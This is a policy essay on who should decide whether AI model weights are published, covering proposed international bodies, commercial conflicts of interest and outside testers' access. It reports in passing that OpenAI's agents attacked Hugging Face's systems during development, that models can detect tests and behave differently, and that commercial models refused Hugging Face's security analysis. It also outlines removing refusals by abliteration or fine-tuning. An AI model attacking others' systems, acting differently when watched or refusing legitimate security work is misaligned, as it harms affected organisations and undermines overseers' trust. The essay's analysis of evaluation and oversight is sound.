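How a ban on Chinese models would affect digital sovereignty depends on what people would use instead. CFG warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. A European company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing does, but it depends on China for the next version, which the October controls could delay. If Europe banned these models, many companies would probably turn to American hosted ones, which their developers can switch off.

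### Whether national authority is futile

Many opponents of restrictions conclude that a national rule is pointless while China allows open releases. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open models. R Street's *Model Panic* says the test is whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI when open releases spread innovation worldwide.

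They are right about models weaker than the best Chinese open weights. Blocking Amazon's Ergo in early December, for example, would have deprived American companies of a domestic option and protected almost nobody, because the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public.

The argument is much weaker for the most capable models, which American companies keep private. In March 2026, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* put the strongest open-weight models about 15% behind closed ones in performance. If an American company published its best weights, attackers everywhere would have them that day, instead of waiting months for a Chinese developer to catch up. Chinese developers could also build on the published model, which might help them match the next one sooner. American authority matters because it covers the most capable models first.

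The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Suppose a new model can find 3,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and programmers repair 25 a day. If they start when the closed model appears, and an equally capable open model follows 93 days later, they will have repaired 2,325 by then. If the developer instead publishes the weights immediately, attackers can look for all 3,000 on the first day. Three months is much less useful against a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer.

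The argument for national authority also assumes that American companies stay ahead in the abilities that matter. Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding showed that a Chinese open model can lead in a particular skill. If one led in hacking or biology, an American rule would come too late, and only the developer or the Chinese government could prevent the release. American restrictions would gain more time if Beijing held back comparable models, whether for its own reasons or under an agreement between the two governments.

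## Proposals for an international body to decide

An agreement between the United States and China would bind the governments that host nearly all the leading developers. People in other countries would still have no say, even though weights published with permission from only one country become available in every country as soon as they are uploaded.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argue that AI's harms cross borders so easily that a country's own rules may not protect its people. They also expect governments to regulate too little, because each fears losing ground to rivals. If Brazil required safety tests before an open release and Canada attracted developers by requiring none, Brazilians would still face the risks of models released in Canada. A common standard would give both countries less reason to be lenient.

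An international body's mistakes would apply everywhere. If it wrongly blocked the release of a safe model, developers in other countries could not release a similar one either.

### The main designs

Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describe four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess risks and benefits, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It could advise governments on which abilities are dangerous.
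- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps check whether they comply.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop or buy advanced AI and make it available to countries that the market serves poorly. It could decide whether to publish its own models, but not anyone else's.
- An AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to models, which could lead to better tests.

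Only the Governance Organization might gain power over other people's releases. Ho and colleagues define compliance checks broadly enough to include issuing licences, though they mostly discuss checks on how well countries regulate.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops that idea in detail. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to license large data centres, the companies that train advanced models, and the models themselves. Trager and colleagues suggest covering models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

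Under this system, a developer would send its national regulator details of a model before training it. The regulator would control access to the finished model and require protection against unauthorised copying of the weights. An open release would therefore need the regulator's consent, and the international standard would limit its discretion to give it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a similar agency and a ban on advanced chip imports by countries without certified regulation.

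Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). One multinational institution would develop the world's most advanced AI, and its member countries would ban everyone else from training models above a computing limit, which they also suggest setting at 10²⁴ operations. Cloud computing companies would block larger training runs. The consortium would work in highly secure facilities cut off from the internet, vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, and check that its products were safe before releasing them.

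The consortium would hold all seven powers over a release. Outsiders would have no comparable weights to publish, because nobody else could lawfully train such a model. But the consortium would also test and approve the models it built, a conflict of interest that independent panels are meant to avoid. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also apply before any release decision. Major governments would agree to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so there would be no such weights to publish. The drafters call many of their numerical limits guesses and suggest that a real treaty might leave such details to later agreements, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with inspections.

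| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests the model | Who approves an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | The organization | Not specified | National authorities, unless the organization gains licensing power |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | The organization, with regulators and companies | The developer or outside testers | The national regulator |
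| Consortium (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The consortium | The consortium | The consortium |
| Draft treaty | The countries that join | Not applicable to a banned model | Nobody, in the case of superintelligence |

### A disputed release under certification

Suppose the regulator in country A approves an open-weight model, and the developer plans to publish it in ten days. Testers in country B have tried the hosted version and believe that, without its safeguards, the model could help an amateur shut down a water treatment plant.

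Country A's regulator carries out the inspection. Trager and colleagues prefer this arrangement because international inspectors might learn a company's technical secrets and pass them on. Country B can send Country A its evidence and complain to the International AI Organization. The organization can examine whether Country A has adequate rules and enforces them, but it can't overturn the approval because it judges countries rather than individual models.

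If the organization finds that A's regulation is inadequate, it can withdraw A's certificate. Other countries would then refuse imports of products that rely on A's AI, and they might also stop selling chips to A. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that write these restrictions into their own laws. The sanctions would then apply automatically, without each government having to find the political will to punish A.

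All of this would take months, and the weights would be public on the eleventh day. The sanction might make A's regulator stricter about the next model, but it would do nothing about this one. It would also penalise A's whole AI industry for one decision, so the organization might hesitate to use it.

Governments could partly fix this by requiring notice. A's regulator might have to announce its approval 30 days before publication, and a credible challenge from another country would suspend the release until a small international team had tested the model. That would give the international body a temporary veto. Rival countries could abuse this process, so a challenger would need to present test results.

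Trager and colleagues' worry about secrets applies less to open-weight models than to hosted ones. A developer about to publish its weights has little reason to hide them from foreign testers, though it may still want to protect its training data and methods.

### What nuclear and aviation rules imply for files

People often propose an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators, not the agency, license nuclear reactors. The agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons, and the agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues note that the Council's response can be slow and contentious.

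Inspectors can do this work because uranium and plutonium are scarce, physical and measurable. They can weigh a store of plutonium to check whether ten kilograms are missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, and an inspector who watches a company delete one copy cannot know whether another exists.

Advanced chips resemble nuclear material more closely than weights do. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization they propose could track who owns AI chips and where the chips are. Tracking could reveal that a company was training a large model and give other governments time to ask about its plans, but it would not stop the company from uploading the model's weights.

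The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, is the closer model for certification. ICAO sets safety standards and audits how well countries oversee their airlines and airports. It does not license pilots or approve individual aircraft. After a 2016 audit raised a serious concern about Kyrgyzstan's oversight, experts from four countries went there to train its officials, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the problem.

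Individual countries impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that does not meet ICAO standards. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

These aviation measures work because an aircraft has to land somewhere, and countries can refuse to let it land. The Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms also relies on importing countries being able to refuse shipments. But model weights arrive over the internet without a border check, so the most a country can refuse is the developer's paid services.

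### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments and companies signed the newest declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), they accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Hugging Face also signed.

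The United States and China did not sign the Call, and neither did Google, Meta, Amazon, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. It therefore lacks the signatures of the governments with the most power over frontier developers and the companies that release the strongest open-weight models.

The developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models, including by "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They say it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they do not promise any particular action or give anyone else a say in their releases. They commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes copies on other people's computers.

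The signatories of the Paris Call agree to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so authority stays with each country. They also plan to publish test results in a common format and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the Call lacked enforcement power.

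The Call also supports the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national AI institutes and can help countries compare their tests. For instance, if British and Japanese testers used the same method to remove a model's safeguards, they could more easily resolve a disagreement over the results. The network has no power to approve or stop a release.

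On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His appeal gives no institution authority over open weights. Governments would have to negotiate any such authority.

The United States and China have made some progress between themselves. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. According to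 Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, China added in its account of the talks that the two countries could jointly prevent misuse of AI.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange comes closest to the question of open weights. If American testers showed Chinese officials how to retrain a model as an attacker would, the officials could ask better questions when a company registered a planned open release. After the meeting, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). None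 of the commitments the two governments have announced covers the publication of weights.

### Whether the great powers would submit

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions. If an AI agency relied on the Council for enforcement, the United States and China, where the leading developers are, could block any penalty against themselves. Trager and colleagues consider making their proposed organization an independent non-profit instead. They also suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology.

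Trade sanctions would avoid the veto, but they would be weakest against the United States and China. American companies design most of the advanced AI chips, so other countries could hardly threaten to cut off the American supply. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so China has less to lose from new sanctions. Sanctions would work better against countries with smaller AI industries, but those countries' models matter less.

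The system would therefore depend on Washington and Beijing wanting it. They have some reason to. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members share an interest in keeping smaller actors from using open models to threaten them. But China also gains influence when foreign companies build on Chinese weights, and in November Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported little American support for a global regulator.

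### Speed and access

Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting is slow, and that frontier models can be outdated and widely available a year later. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure of their proposed organization within six months of a summit and settle the standards afterward. Six months is about twice as long as the best open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones in early December. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that building such institutions may instead take years or decades.

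A small group of countries could move faster and admit others later. Ho and colleagues caution that countries left out at the start may be harder to recruit. They would have reason to distrust rules that others had written.

Poorer countries could lose the most from a strict international body. A university in Nairobi can download an open-weight model, adapt it to Swahili and keep using it whatever happens to the developer. If a board dominated by rich countries blocked the next model, the university's only alternative might be a hosted model it couldn't afford. Trager and colleagues mention weighting the body's votes by national income to keep powerful states involved, but that would give the United States and China together roughly 40% of the votes, although nearly four-fifths of the world's people live elsewhere.

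The designs offer poorer countries some compensation. The organization Trager and colleagues propose would inspect companies on behalf of countries that cannot afford their own regulator, and Ho and colleagues' Collaborative could supply models suited to local languages and needs. An international body could also adopt a rule that it would refuse an open release only if the developer offered poorer countries cheap hosted access. The university in Nairobi could then use the model, but it would depend on a foreign company's servers. Ho and colleagues say that access may achieve little without training and infrastructure, and that sharing powerful general-purpose models could spread the abilities the body was trying to contain.

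### What inspectors could verify

Arms control treaties often fail over verification, because each side suspects the other of cheating in secret. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would be easier to verify, since a release that anyone can download is hard to hide. Foreign governments would usually discover a violation quickly, though an anonymous upload could leave them unsure whom to blame.

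Preventing the violation is much harder, because inspectors would have to find the model before its release. Large training runs need thousands of chips, which governments can monitor. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more organisations could train it without attracting attention. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the computing limit over time, which would bring universities and ordinary companies under the control of an institution designed for a few frontier developers.

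## Whether commercial interests distort release decisions

Any body that decides on weight releases, from a company's board to an international organisation, has interests of its own. It has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose from a decision in a way that could bias its judgement of what is best for the people affected, even if it resists that bias.

### The developer's incentives

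Suppose a developer expects to gain b from publishing a model's weights, after subtracting lost sales. With probability p, the release causes harm valued at H, so the expected harm is pH. The developer bears only a share s of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. The release also gives other people benefits worth e, which the developer ignores. The developer publishes if b is greater than s × pH, but society gains if b + e is greater than pH.

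| | Too much release | Too little release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain (b) | $50 million | −$200 million |
| Benefit to others (e) | $100 million | $900 million |
| Expected harm (pH) | 1% of $50 billion = $500 million | 0.1% of $50 billion = $50 million |
| Developer's share of the harm, at s = 5% | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| What the developer does | Publishes | Withholds |
| Effect on society of publishing | Loses $350 million | Gains $650 million |

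One developer might publish a dangerous model because other people bear 95% of the expected harm, while another might withhold a much safer model because publishing it would cost $200 million in lost subscriptions.

Hugging Face's experience shows a benefit of open weights that a closed developer may ignore. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but these refused for security reasons. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead.

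A developer that hopes to profit may also underestimate the danger. Suppose the first developer had to pay for all the harm but had convinced itself that p was 0.05% instead of 1%. It would expect to pay $25 million and would still publish.

### Who profits from open weights

Nvidia benefits when more people run AI models, because many of them need its chips. Three days after the July open letter, it launched an alliance with more than 25 other companies to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia also said the world needs closed models, whose developers are among the company's largest customers.

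A company that trails the leaders can undercut their prices by releasing its model weights. If a leading lab charges $30 a month for a model and a challenger publishes an equally good one, customers can get similar results for little more than the cost of computing. The challenger loses little if it earns its money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters explained Meta's openness as this kind of latecomer's tactic.

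Closed labs have a commercial interest in restricting open models. Good open models limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. However, Axios notes that restrictions could also make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which might hurt the closed labs too.

Publishing a model can also keep competitors out. In October 2022 Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, preferably before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (Willison 2026, quoting the email from *Musk v. Altman*). The email is unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive for openness, but OpenAI published no open-weight language model for almost three more years,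 so the motive was not decisive.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023. That July, it made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*. Zuckerberg explained that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2024).

In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer than closed ones, and that publishing any one model would not give away a large advantage. But a year later, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he told investors that some models had become too big for most people to use, and wondered whether sharing them was "primarily helping competitors". He also said that models approaching superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

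Meta kept its next major model, Muse Spark, closed when it launched in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that Meta's shares rose 6% that day, but investors may have been responding to the model's quality. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, gave a safety reason for keeping the model closed. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes him saying that early training had triggered high-risk areas, "particularly around bio risk". Before the launch, Axios reported that Meta planned to release open versions later, after checking their safety, while keeping some parts proprietary.

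In August Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models, along with the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he worried more about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific risks others discussed. He also warned that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'.

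Meta published a version of Muse Spark's weights in October, six months after the original launch. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said that the model had received extra safety training and met the company's own thresholds for release. By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

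The commercial explanation fits most of this history. Meta gave models away while it had little to sell, then kept its best model closed once it was trying to compete at the frontier. Safety would also explain the recent pattern, because the most capable model is often the most dangerous. Outsiders could judge Wang's explanation better if Meta published the original biology results and showed that the extra training had solved the problem. But Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before publishing the full evaluation report.

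Zuckerberg's remark about helping competitors shows that Meta considers its commercial interests when it decides what to publish, but not that those interests led to a wrong decision. Keeping a dangerous model private is the right choice even if the company does it partly for money.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI cited safety when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and by 2023 it was calling its earlier openness "just not wise". In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's sudden success, Altman said OpenAI had "been on the wrong side of history" on the issue, according to *OpenAI teases a new open source AI model*.

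OpenAI gave partly commercial reasons for publishing gpt-oss. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, saying that startups and developers wanted models they could adapt and run on their own machines. When the model came out, Altman told Fortune (2025) that the company wanted to get AI to as many people as possible. These reasons are compatible, since customers' demand for open weights is also evidence that people benefit from them.

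In July 2026 OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models and distillation. But a spokesperson told Axios that progress by Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists the company believed in access.

Anthropic's position is harder to test, because the company has always kept its models' weights private and has never had a commercial reason to release them. Amodei's July statement for Anthropic described open-weight models without dangerous abilities as "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

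Amodei supported tighter controls on chips for China and action against large-scale distillation. Both would slow Chinese companies whose open models compete with Anthropic's. His stated reason was to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority through AI.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell access to closed models, yet only Anthropic refused to sign the July letter. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI's did neither. Commercial position alone therefore cannot explain what these companies say.

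OpenAI and Google signed the letter, but that is weak evidence that they acted on principle, because signing did not oblige them to publish anything. Anthropic's support for the stricter bill is somewhat better evidence, since the bill would have bound Anthropic. Still, a company can gain from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its competitors more.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes their exchange in August. Sacks compared the proposed regulator to the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval while China went ahead.

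Commercial interests could distort release decisions even if every company faced the same rule. If testing cost $20 million a year, it would consume a fifth of the revenue of a company that earned $100 million, but only about 0.03% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was reportedly on course to earn.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most advanced models. He wanted to leave room for open weights while addressing their specific risks. He also argued that open models only partly prevent concentration of power, because people still need expensive computing to train and run them.

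The exemptions are a good answer to the charge in the case of a small startup. They are a weaker answer for a large open-weight developer such as Meta, which would have to meet the same standard as Anthropic without being able to monitor its users. Large open-weight developers are also the most able to force down Anthropic's prices.

Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Large chains may find those rules easier to follow, but diners are better off with them. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, although opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

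Even if Amodei is sincere, a rule can entrench Anthropic, and a rule that Anthropic profits from can still be worth having. Sacks's background as an investor doesn't make him wrong either. Legislators would learn more by estimating how much harm a rule would prevent and how many competitors it would exclude than by trying to determine Amodei's motives.

An exemption from regulation can also favour the leading closed labs. The White House's August framework left out open models, and some people feared that customers would therefore prefer "government-approved" closed ones, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models for review.

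### Reviewers, officials and academics

Moving the decision outside the company replaces the developer's conflict of interest with other people's. Evaluators paid by a developer have a conflict because the developer can take its business elsewhere. Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict when bond issuers pay them. Moody's began charging issuers instead of investors in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie later found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds during the years when only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

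Officials can gain credit for a national industry's success, while the harm from a release may come after they leave office or fall on people abroad. In the terms used above, their b is political and their s is small. They may also want to reward supporters or punish critics. Brockman gave $26 million to a political fund supporting Trump, making him one of the president's top donors in January 2026, according to Fortune. In July, after months of dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, senior Pentagon official Emil Michael claimed that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter" than Anthropic.

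None of this proves that a donation or a grudge changed any decision, including the order against Fable 5. But if such officials approved OpenAI's next release and refused Anthropic's, they would struggle to persuade anyone that they had judged both fairly.

Foreign governments may fear losing access to American models. According to Kahn, Britain began studying how much it would lose without the best ones, partly because of the Fable order. A British regulator might hesitate to oppose an American company's release if it feared that the company or Washington would respond by restricting access.

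Academics may depend on open models for their work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, told Axios in July that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers like him know the benefits of openness better than almost anyone, so a panel should hear from them. But they also receive some of those benefits, so a panel made up only of such researchers could give too little weight to people who never use the models but would bear the harm.

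### What might reduce the conflicts

Disclosing interests is the easiest remedy, but it can make advice more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. A release panel should therefore publish its members' interests but not assume that this solves the problem. Disclosure also misses private motives. Altman's 2022 email, for example, became public only because of a lawsuit.

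Liability raises s, so the developer bears more of the harm. Full liability would stop the harmful release in the table, but it could also stop useful ones, because the developer still ignores the benefit to others. The developer and society would apply the same test if s equalled 1 − e/pH, which is 80% in the first case. Liability cannot help in the second case, where the developer would lose money even if it bore none of the harm. That case would require a subsidy, or a reward such as the Manhattan Institute's antitrust protection.

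Liability can discourage companies from supplying general-purpose materials, as happened with medical implants. After patients sued companies that had supplied materials for faulty jaw implants, several suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that innovation in implants then fell sharply. Congress eventually gave suppliers some protection. Open-weight developers are in a similar position, since other people turn their models into products. Unlike a materials supplier, though, they can't refuse a careless customer, because anyone can download published weights.

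Recusal means that people with a conflict of interest take no part in a decision. Peter Lurie and colleagues found that removing members with conflicts from the expert committees that advise the FDA on drugs would often have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed the result of any meeting they examined. Genevieve Pham-Kanter later found that members with financial ties only to the company under review had a 63% chance of voting for its drug, compared with 52% for members in general. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

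A release panel could exclude people tied to the developer or its main rival without excluding everyone who has worked in the industry. A company can't recuse itself from its own release, but it can give the decision to people with no financial stake.

The evidence for pooled funding is stronger. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a new way of auditing factories' pollution. Factories had previously chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. In the experiment, auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory's emissions as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it does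 not show how much pooled funding would achieve without the rechecks.

Drug regulation shows that pooled fees can put new pressures on a regulator. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has agreed to deadlines. Reviews became much faster, but Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. An AI regulator funded by developers would need to stop them from bargaining over how much time its testers get.

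The last remedy is to separate testing from approval, so that the people who test a model do not also judge the results. Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. This takes some power from the managers who want to publish. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

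Antidepressant trials show why a separate approver also needs all the results. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials that companies had registered with the FDA with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of those in the journals looked positive, because companies had left many failures unpublished or presented them as successes. A regulator of model weights could likewise require developers to register their safety tests before running them and to submit every result. A developer that retrained its model in ten ways to see how dangerous it could become would then have to report all ten attempts.

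## Whether outsiders can know enough to decide

An outside body with no stake in a release can still decide badly if it knows too little about the model. The developer may not have shown it the training data, internal test results or unreleased models, and it may lack the staff, computing power or skill to find out what the model can do.

A government could not quickly build a team that knows how to retrain a large model, even if a law made companies hand over their records within a week. The Institute for Security and Technology judges that the US government currently lacks the model access, methods and talent to test frontier models. It does have classified intelligence and specialists in biological and nuclear weapons, who know things a developer may not, such as which laboratory steps real weapons programmes have failed at. But it would need new security clearances and data-sharing arrangements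 before those specialists could use that knowledge to test models.

### Kinds of access

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes access by which part of a model someone can reach, what they may do with it, and who they are. A developer might let a university send questions to a model, let a regulator inspect the training data, and let a contractor retrain the weights.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three main kinds:

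- Black-box access lets a reviewer send the model questions and read its answers.
- White-box access includes the weights and the calculations inside the model. The reviewer can design stronger attacks, study how the model produces its answers, and retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access covers the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

If a reviewer with only black-box access asks a model how to grow a virus and it refuses, the reviewer can't tell whether it is unable to answer or was trained not to. A reviewer with the weights can train the model to stop refusing and ask again. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, because finding no danger after an afternoon of questions is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none after a month of retraining.

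*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any model, shows how the model behaves, and carries less risk than handing over the weights. It may be enough for some hosted models. But publishing the weights gives every attacker white-box access, so a reviewer with only black-box access can't test everything attackers will be able to do with an open release.

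### Testing a model as an attacker would

Outside reviewers can test a hosted model together with its filters and the developer's checks on users. To judge an open release, they need the weights, permission to fine-tune them (train the model further on chosen examples), and time to find out how easily the safeguards can be removed. OpenAI's own staff tested gpt-oss this way. An outside team would need to choose its own training examples, because a poor choice can make a dangerous model look weak.

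Testers need time because a model that fails in a few attempts may still succeed for an attacker, who can let it try thousands of times. If a retrained model completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes. With a hundred attempts, that chance falls to 0.6%. In the NIST test where Kimi K3 had no successes in 41 attempts, the true success rate could have been as high as about 7%, assuming every attempt had the same chance.

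Retraining the largest models also takes a lot of hardware. A common method of retraining every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight. For Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, that comes to about 45 terabytes, or the memory of 560 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Other methods need far fewer chips because they train only a small set of added weights. But a team that can afford only these methods may underestimate what a hostile government could do with the model.

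The developer can make testing easier by supplying a version of the model that was never trained to refuse requests. Kembery and colleagues also suggest an interface through which outsiders can fine-tune a model without receiving a copy. The developer could switch the interface off if something went wrong. But the developer could also watch the testers and block the most dangerous training examples, so the interface would suit early tests better than a final review.

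Giving outsiders a copy of the weights creates a risk of theft. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A leak a few days before an approved open release does little damage, but if reviewers refuse the release, a leak makes the weights available anyway. Reviewers should therefore test the weights in a secure facility when they might refuse.

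### Full access after the decision

Once a developer publishes the weights, any laboratory with enough computing power can retrain the model for as long as it likes, but its findings come too late to prevent the release. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1 on 30 September 2025, eight months after the weights came out. AISI was much faster with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its results still appeared the month after the weights did. Such findings can warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

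Access shortly before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that outside testers, including Apollo itself, have often received only the final version of a model, just before launch. Some risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during development, so testing the final version could not have prevented the attack. Models can also detect tests and may then behave differently.

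If testers discover two days before the announced date of an open release that the model can provide too much information about viruses, filtering the training data and retraining it could take months. The company would therefore have a strong incentive to argue that the finding was not serious.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, including details it can't safely publish. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

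METR's first report from this work is the best recent evidence of what outsiders can learn with deep access, though it concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not whether to publish weights. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

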